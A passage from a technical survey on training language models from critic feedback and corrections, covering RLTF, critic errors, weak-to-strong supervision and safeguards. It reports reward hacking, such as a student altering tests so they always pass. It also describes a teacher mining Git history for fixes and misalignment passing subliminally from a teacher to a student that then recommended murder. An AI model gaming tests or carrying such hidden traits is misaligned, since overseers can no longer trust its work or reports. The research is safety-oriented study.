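The methods so far take their targets from a teacher's solutions or token probabilities. In Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF), Song and colleagues need only a critic that can give written feedback. The student answers a question $x_0$ with $y_0$, and the critic comments on the answer. The student then reads $x_1$, which contains the question, the first answer and the critique, and writes a revision $y_1$. The student won't have a critique when it is in use, so the goal is to make its first answer as good as the revision.

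The self-distillation version, RLTF-SD, trains the student to give $y_1$ in response to $x_0$ alone. The student wrote $y_1$ with the critique in view, so a strict policy gradient for first answers needs an importance weight:

$$\Delta\theta \propto w\,A(y_1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0), \qquad w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)}{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_1)}.$$

The fraction is the student's probability of writing $y_1$ without the critique, divided by its probability of writing $y_1$ with the critique. It makes the expected update equal to what it would be if the student had sampled $y_1$ as a first answer.

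This weighting is correct on average but very noisy, because the weight for a whole answer is a product over its tokens. For a 200-token answer, the weight is about 0.00004 if every token is 5% less likely without the critique, and about 17,000 if every token is 5% more likely. A single answer with a weight that large can dominate a batch. Song and colleagues tried two standard ways of limiting the weights token by token, but training was still unstable.

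Song and colleagues got better results by leaving the weight out. This resembles SFT on the revisions, with each revision's update multiplied by its advantage. The update is no longer an exact policy gradient for the first answer, but they judge this bias less harmful than the noise. Leaving the weight out may also let the student learn more from good revisions. If a critique makes a good solution 1,000 times more likely, the full weight multiplies that solution's update by a thousandth, which discourages large changes towards what the student has just learned.

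### Choosing the baseline

The advantage still needs a baseline. The standard choice in GRPO would be the average reward of the revisions, but this works poorly when the critic is good. If 95% of revisions are correct, all eight in a group are correct with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. The revisions in such a group would all have the same reward, so their advantages would be zero and the student would learn nothing from them, even if its first answers were almost all wrong.

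RLTF-SD instead subtracts the average reward of the first answers:

$$A(y_1^i) = r(y_1^i) - \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(y_0^j).$$

If only one of eight first answers is correct but all eight revisions are, each revision gets an advantage of +0.875. The baseline rises as the student's first answers improve, so correct revisions get a smaller advantage and have less influence on training. Their advantage reaches zero when all the first answers are correct. A group provides no signal only if all the first answers and revisions are correct or all of them are wrong.

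Another option is to subtract only the reward of the first answer that led to the revision. Song and colleagues show that this is usually noisier, and it gives no credit to a good revision whenever the first answer was also correct.

RLTF-SD also runs ordinary reinforcement learning on both turns, so the student's first answers can still earn rewards, including for approaches the critic never mentioned.

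### Predicting the critique

The second version, called feedback modelling or RLTF-FM, never trains the first answer on the revision. It adds a loss for predicting what the critic wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = -\log\pi_\theta(c_0 \mid x_0, y_0),$$

where $c_0$ is the critique. Reinforcement learning over both turns continues alongside it. The student learns to recognise its mistakes, and because the same parameters also produce its answers, this can improve the answers too. Critique Fine-Tuning relies on the same effect. Predicting critiques provides a training signal even when every attempt fails, the situation in which Song and colleagues' $1/\varepsilon_0$ argument makes rewards least informative. It also doesn't push the student towards any particular solution, so it should restrict exploration less than imitating revisions.

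The student was Llama-3.1-8B and the critic a 235B Qwen3 model. All scores are for first answers, without a critique:

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
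| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| LitBench stories, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The first three tests are logic and grid puzzles. On Knights and Knaves, where the student must work out who is lying, both versions more than doubled GRPO's score. Song and colleagues note that reinforcement learning alone can get stuck on a bad strategy, such as declaring every problem impossible, and that a critique can get the student out of it. Binary Matrix is an exception, because two-turn GRPO already reached 0.950 without a special method for learning from the critiques.

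The gains in mathematics were much smaller, between 2 and 8 points on MATH500. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the difference between 0.058 and 0.088 is about one problem. Song and colleagues suggest that feedback helps most when the training and test problems are alike, as they are for the puzzles. Predicting the critique worked better than self-distillation on the puzzles and MATH500, but worse on creative writing.

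To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced them with a single sentence telling the student whether its answer was correct. RLTF-SD then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so a second try and a verdict cannot explain the full gain. However, a 235B critic can include much of the solution in its critique, and the test doesn't separate the benefit of diagnosing the mistake from that of supplying the missing step. The table also omits the critic's computation.

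SFT on only the correct revisions also did worse than RLTF-SD. The failed revisions were also useful for training, because a baseline lets the student learn to avoid them.

### When to shift from correction to reward

Corrections are most useful while the student rarely succeeds, and rewards become informative once successes appear. As the student's success rate rises from 1% to 20%, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from 8% to 83%. A reasonable rule is therefore to start shifting weight from corrections to the reward once a good share of groups contain both successes and failures.

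The weight on corrections is best reduced for each task separately. A student with an average success rate of 50% may solve half the tasks every time and the other half never. If the weight fades on a fixed schedule, as in KDRL, it would fall just as fast for the unsolved tasks as for the rest. LUFFY, SRPO and RLTF-SD avoid this because their corrections depend on the results within each group of attempts at a task.

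Jiang and colleagues describe another method, which uses SFT while the student's performance is below a threshold and reinforcement learning once it is above. Song and Zheng's survey includes RetireOPD, which permanently drops the teacher once the student is close enough to it in both behaviour and success rate, saving the compute needed to run it. The survey also includes CataOPD, which gives the student extra attempts before asking the teacher for help, so it samples more from the student and uses the teacher less.

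Removing the teacher does not always help. SAF-OPD gradually reduces its teacher's signal to zero, which helped a 4B student in mathematics, but its smallest coding model did worse than one trained with distillation alone. A small student with a much better teacher may still have more to gain from the teacher than from its own exploration.

It is less clear whether the signals should be used at the same time. In *Sequential Beats Joint*, Song and Zheng report that distillation followed by GRPO did better than several combined methods on logic tasks, with a smaller lead or a tie in mathematics. KDRL's combined update beat distillation alone and GRPO alone, but Xu and colleagues did not compare it with running one after the other. The results are therefore compatible, and a trainer with a strong fixed teacher has good reason to try distillation followed by GRPO first.

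Shifting to reinforcement learning too late also causes problems. In the date-bug example, each extra round of imitating the critic's patch makes the model less likely to produce the better replacement, which makes it harder to recover by reinforcement learning. A trainer can watch for this by checking pass@k as well as average success before each new round of corrections.

### When the teacher and the reward disagree

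In a combined update, the reward and the teacher can push the probability of the same action in opposite directions. In the date-bug example, the replacement works 90% of the time and the patch 60%, but the student tries the replacement only 1% of the time and otherwise uses the patch. Suppose the teacher gives the replacement a probability of only 0.1%. In KDRL's update, the teacher's term for the replacement is $\log(0.001/0.01) = -2.30$, while its average advantage under GRPO is about +0.61. With $\beta$ at 0.005, the teacher's term subtracts only about 0.01, so the replacement becomes more common. The two terms would balance at a $\beta$ of roughly a quarter. Under pure distillation, the replacement becomes rarer because there is no reward term to offset the teacher's.

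If the student tries a better action that the teacher does not favour, a small weight on the teacher helps the student keep it. But a small weight also makes the teacher less useful for introducing new actions, which is a reason to start with a high weight and reduce it during training.

The trainer can also use the outcome to choose which of the teacher's grades to keep. OPDVR, which Song and Zheng describe, keeps a grade if it makes a token in a correct answer more likely or a token in a wrong answer less likely, and discards the rest. Reversing the rule gave worse results even though it discarded a similar number of grades, so the improvement did not come simply from using fewer of them. If the teacher approves of a token in a failed attempt, another method, CAST, reverses the grade instead of discarding it, which makes the token less likely.

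In other methods, the reward determines the direction of every update and the teacher affects only its size. In Distilled RL, for example, the teacher's probabilities determine how credit for a successful answer is divided among its tokens. The student therefore never has to match the teacher, and Song and Zheng report that the student's gains lasted longer than those from distillation or from simple mixtures of the teacher and reward signals.

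These rules give the outcome priority over the teacher's judgement, which is safer for short answers than for long agent tasks. If the student opens `timezone.py`, as the teacher recommends, but then makes a typo and fails the tests, OPDVR would discard the teacher's approval of the right file, and CAST would turn it into a penalty. In He and colleagues' household tasks, failed rollouts typically went wrong only after several turns, so many earlier actions were probably fine. For such tasks, the trainer can test a disputed action by returning to the state where the student took it and running the student several times from each alternative. The success rates then show whether the teacher's choice is better for this student, but this requires extra rollouts.

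## When the critic's corrections are wrong

When a teacher and a reward disagree, the teacher may simply be wrong. A critic can go wrong in four ways, which affect the student differently. In the invoice task, they could look like this:

| Fault | What the critic does | What the student may learn |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Replaces "open `timezone.py`", the right step, with "open `format.py`" | To avoid the right file |
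| Missed error | Leaves "open `format.py`" unchanged | That the wrong file was a good choice |
| Unusable correction | Names the faulty line before the student has read anything that points to it | To guess line numbers |
| Inherited habit | Opens the right file, but always looks for a ready-made fix in the project's history first | To look for a ready-made fix too |

### False alarms

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early GPT-4 critic trained to review code. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs or raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, and critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both. Selecting longer or shorter critiques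 changed this balance, but the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training.

*Be My Tutor* (Byeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) later measured how often feedback turns a right answer into a wrong one. The experiment trained pairs of 8B models, each stronger in a different science. Each model commented on the other's answers, and the comments were added to the prompt of a self-teacher. In one case, a student had correctly ruled out a high value for a molecule's fat solubility because the molecule had polar groups. The tutor stressed the molecule's large aromatic structure instead, and the revised answer was wrong. In another case, the question was about a damped oscillator, but the tutor discussed the density and stability of materials.

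The researchers classed a tutor as reliable if its scores in the two subjects were close enough to the best available. Reliable tutors' feedback broke 2.77% of correct answers, compared with 6.53% for the others. The rates rose with the difficulty of the problem:

| Student's wrong attempts out of eight | Reliable tutor | Less reliable tutor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1.13% | 4.75% |
| 0 to 4 | 2.35% | 5.54% |
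| 5 to 7 | 5.42% | 13.73% |
| 7 | 13.79% | 21.88% |

A model can also lose a correct answer by chance when it answers a question again, so the gap between the tutors is more informative than either rate alone. Even with the unreliable tutors included, training with feedback improved scores in both physics and chemistry, though less than training with only the reliable tutors. Without feedback, the student that was stronger in physics got worse at physics.

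Unnecessary corrections become a larger share of all corrections as the student improves. Suppose a critic changes 5% of good actions and 70% of bad ones. If the student acts well on 90 turns out of 100, the critic makes 4.5 unnecessary corrections and 7 necessary ones on average, so 39% are unnecessary. If the student acts well on 98 turns, the figures are 4.9 and 1.4, so 78% are unnecessary. A critic that was useful early in training can therefore become harmful even if its error rates stay the same. Sending the critic only failed rollouts, as LEAP does, protects the good actions in successful ones.

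### Missed errors and misled teachers

The effect of a missed error depends on whether the trainer treats an unchanged step as approved. LEAP's WebShop prompt tells the teacher to copy reasonable steps, so an error the teacher overlooks becomes a training target. If the trainer uses only the steps the critic changed, the error has no direct effect on the update, and the critic may catch it in a later round.

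A teacher that grades tokens can miss an error because the student's text has misled it. Song and Zheng describe a study of mathematical reasoning in which a fixed teacher became less likely to reach the right answer when it continued from longer pieces of student text. OPD-Aha, another study they cite, gave the teacher a close-up of the relevant part of an image, but the teacher's preference still shifted from the correct answer towards the student's wrong one as it read more of the student's faulty reasoning. In such cases, close agreement between student and teacher can mean that the teacher has come to favour the student's error.

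One remedy in OPD-Aha compares the teacher's predictions when it sees the real image with those when it sees an empty one, then strengthens whatever the real image contributed. Other methods train the teacher to recover from the student's mistakes. Prep-OPD does this once, before distillation begins, while SCOUT repeats it as the student changes. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher writes a critique of each incorrect rollout, and the method rewrites the rollout after its last error. The trainer then removes the critique, and every token used as a target comes from the student.

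### Correct but unusable corrections

Because SCoRe requires the student to finish the task itself, it screens out some corrections that are right but too advanced for the student. Lyu and colleagues call a task "hard to teach" if the student still fails after five corrections, which they say is rare. They leave such tasks out of fine-tuning and keep some for reinforcement learning. Five failures could mean that the corrections were wrong or that they were too advanced, and either is a reason not to imitate them.

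More training can enable a student to use a correction that was too difficult before. In the pre-training studies that Song and Zheng review, the best teacher depended on both the student's size and how long it trained. A trainer could therefore set difficult corrections aside and try them again after a few rounds.

### Habits and hidden traits

Some of a critic's habits are visible in its text. For example, Tao and colleagues noticed their teacher looking up fixes in Git history and could block it. Other traits can pass to a student through text that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first reported this effect, and *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

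In the main experiment, a prompt told the teacher to prefer owls, and the teacher then wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed outputs that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

Worse traits spread in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, then had it solve school mathematics problems. They kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. A student trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers, some recommending murder, to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

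The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. Putting the same data in a prompt, without training on it, had no effect. Cloud and colleagues also prove a related result for neural networks in general. If teacher and student start with the same parameters and the teacher takes a small training step, training the student to imitate the teacher on any data almost always moves it partly in the direction of that step, and never against it.

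In open models, the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained and prompted. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a common method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size is called its rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

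This weakens the case that hidden traits spread easily, but doesn't settle the question. The most consistent transfer occurred in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public. Nief and colleagues also tested simple preferences, not misalignment. Nature Asia reports that the original researchers, too, consider the traits they tested simplistic and the mechanism unclear.

None of these experiments trained on corrections, which usually contain much less of the teacher's text. The risk is probably lowest when the critic comes from a different model family. Self-teachers are more like the teacher in the owl experiment, which was the student's own starting model with an extra prompt. Anything in a self-teacher's prompt could in principle affect how the student behaves on other tasks.

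### Comparison with reward hacking

In reward hacking, the student exploits an error in the score to earn a high reward without doing the task properly. Suppose a real fix to the billing system passes the tests 60% of the time, while changing the tests to accept yesterday's date always passes. Once the student has tried changing the tests, reinforcement learning will make it do so more often, and the student may end up doing nothing else.

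Imitation gives the student less opportunity to exploit a critic's errors than reinforcement learning does, because the targets do not depend on what the student discovers. SFT copies an error at roughly the rate at which it appears in the data, so if a critic recommends changing the tests in 2% of its corrections, the student learns to do so about 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes an error more frequent when it increases the reward.

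On-policy distillation falls between the two, because the teacher scores text that the student writes. Song and Zheng report that in MiniLLM, an early version of the method, the student quickly learned to write repetitive, short or meaningless answers unless the developers mixed in text from the teacher or corrected for length. This happened even as the student's measured distance from the teacher fell.

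Selecting corrections can bring the problem back. Suppose the critic writes 16 corrections for each mistake and the trainer keeps the one that a judge scores highest. If 2% of the critic's corrections recommend changing the tests, at least one of the 16 will do so for 28% of mistakes. If the judge mistakes passing tests for a good correction and always prefers that one, the share of training targets that recommend changing the tests rises from 2% to 28%, even though the student only imitates.

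The problem can also return when the critic is trained with a reward. A critic rewarded whenever the student's revision passes could learn to recommend changing the tests or to give away the answer. Byeon and colleagues tell their tutors not to reveal answers, and they delete any that the tutors reveal anyway. The critic's behaviour also depends on how the reward is designed. CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning made fewer false claims than ordinary ChatGPT but missed more problems. McAleese and colleagues had asked raters to favour accurate and concise critiques, and most of the code contained a known bug that raters could check the critiques against.

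Cloud and colleagues warn that a model that exploits its rewards might pass that tendency to a student through reasoning that looks harmless, so the student could learn reward hacking without discovering it independently. They did not test this directly, but the possibility is a reason to check how a critic was trained before using its corrections.

### Critics weaker than their students

The most capable models have no stronger model to correct them. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this situation by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. As Huang and colleagues recount, GPT-4 trained under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered:

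$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is one half. The student can outperform its supervisor because it already has much of the ability it needs, and imperfect labels can be enough to convey the task. But *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows theoretically that the supervisor's accuracy and calibration still limit how well the student performs, and that a student trained for too long starts to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

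A weak critic may do better by giving advice than by supplying the right action. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) first tested this without training in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. A 1.7B critic that solved 40% of a set of competition problems commented on an 8B model's answers. The 8B model then revised them, and its score rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems out of 60. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, a 14B model with a smaller critic improved from 61.6% to 72.1%.

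The second attempt may explain much of the IFEval gain. With 16 attempts per prompt, the strong model met the instructions at least once on 77.8% of prompts without revision and 90.8% with it. Deliberately reusing critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where any could be found, still gave 88.0%. On a hard science test, however, these bad critiques removed the benefit. The model scored 83.3% with them, 83.8% without revision and 90.4% with normal critiques.

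Jin and colleagues then trained strong models with a self-teacher given the weak critic's comments. Average success on IFEval rose from 61.6% to about 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The method kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so it needed a way to check answers, which a weak critic lacks. The results support using weak critics where such a check exists, but they do not show that a weak critic alone can supervise a strong model.

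### Whether people can check corrections

To check a score of 0.3, a person has to judge the whole attempt again. A correction offers an alternative to one step, so the person can compare the two actions or try the new one. Checking a correction should be easier when the consequences show up quickly, as when a command fails at once, than when they appear 30 turns later.

Evidence suggests that specific claims in critiques help people find errors. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated answers first rated flawless that poorly only 6% of the time. The two groups are not fully comparable, because the first includes only answers the critic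 had objected to. Some reviewers may also have believed the critique too readily.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. The resulting critiques had fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own, but more than critiques people wrote without it. Writing a critique took a median of about 50 minutes, even though most of the code was short, so people are better suited to checking a sample of corrections than every turn of a long rollout.

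### Safeguards

Tests are the most direct check where they exist, but a passed test does not prove that the correction was good. Suppose 80% of corrections are good, and the student completes the task after 70% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Keeping only the corrections followed by success lowers the share of bad ones from 20% to 12.5%. A stricter check would compare the student's success rates with and without the correction, as for a disputed action.

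Requiring two critics to agree before an action is corrected can greatly reduce unnecessary corrections. Suppose each critic, like the one above, changes 5% of good actions and 70% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, both change only 0.25% of good actions, but also only 49% of bad ones. For the student that acts well on 98 turns out of 100, the share of corrections that are unnecessary falls from 78% to 20%. If the critics come from the same model family, they may make the same mistakes, and the benefit could be much smaller. A critic's own confidence can't replace the second critic, because Song and Zheng report that teacher confidence did not consistently predict reliability in code and mathematics.

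Filtering feedback by its text catches only some faults. Byeon and colleagues made each tutor name a key concept from the question before commenting, and discarded the comment if the question did not contain that concept. The filter removed more than a quarter of all comments, although only about 2.5% named an absent concept. The rest mostly failed for reasons such as a missing label or a concept that was too general. Such a filter can't catch comments that are relevant but wrong. Strict filters can also leave too little to learn from. Song and Zheng describe this problem in a method that admitted only teachers above a reliability threshold.

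Hidden traits are even harder to filter. Neither language models used as classifiers nor manual inspection reliably found them in Cloud and colleagues' data. Nief and colleagues cite a study that blocked the transfer of traits by excluding from training the tokens on which teacher and student made different predictions. Excluding those tokens would defeat the purpose of corrections, because they are where the critic changes what the student does.

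Finally, the task reward can override the critic. In SCoRe's reinforcement learning stage, a student that reaches the right final answer receives the full reward whether or not it followed the teacher's correction, so it loses nothing by ignoring a bad one. A student that fails earns a smaller bonus for matching the correction, even a bad one, and a still smaller bonus for at least avoiding its original mistake. A 7B model judges whether the student's action matches the correction, so the student could also learn to exploit that judge.

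Reinforcement learning corrects only faults that affect the reward. A preference for owls, or a habit of looking up ready-made fixes, can survive any amount of training on tasks where it doesn't lower the reward. A trainer has to look for such traits separately, with questions unrelated to the training tasks and with tests where the model can't look up a fix.
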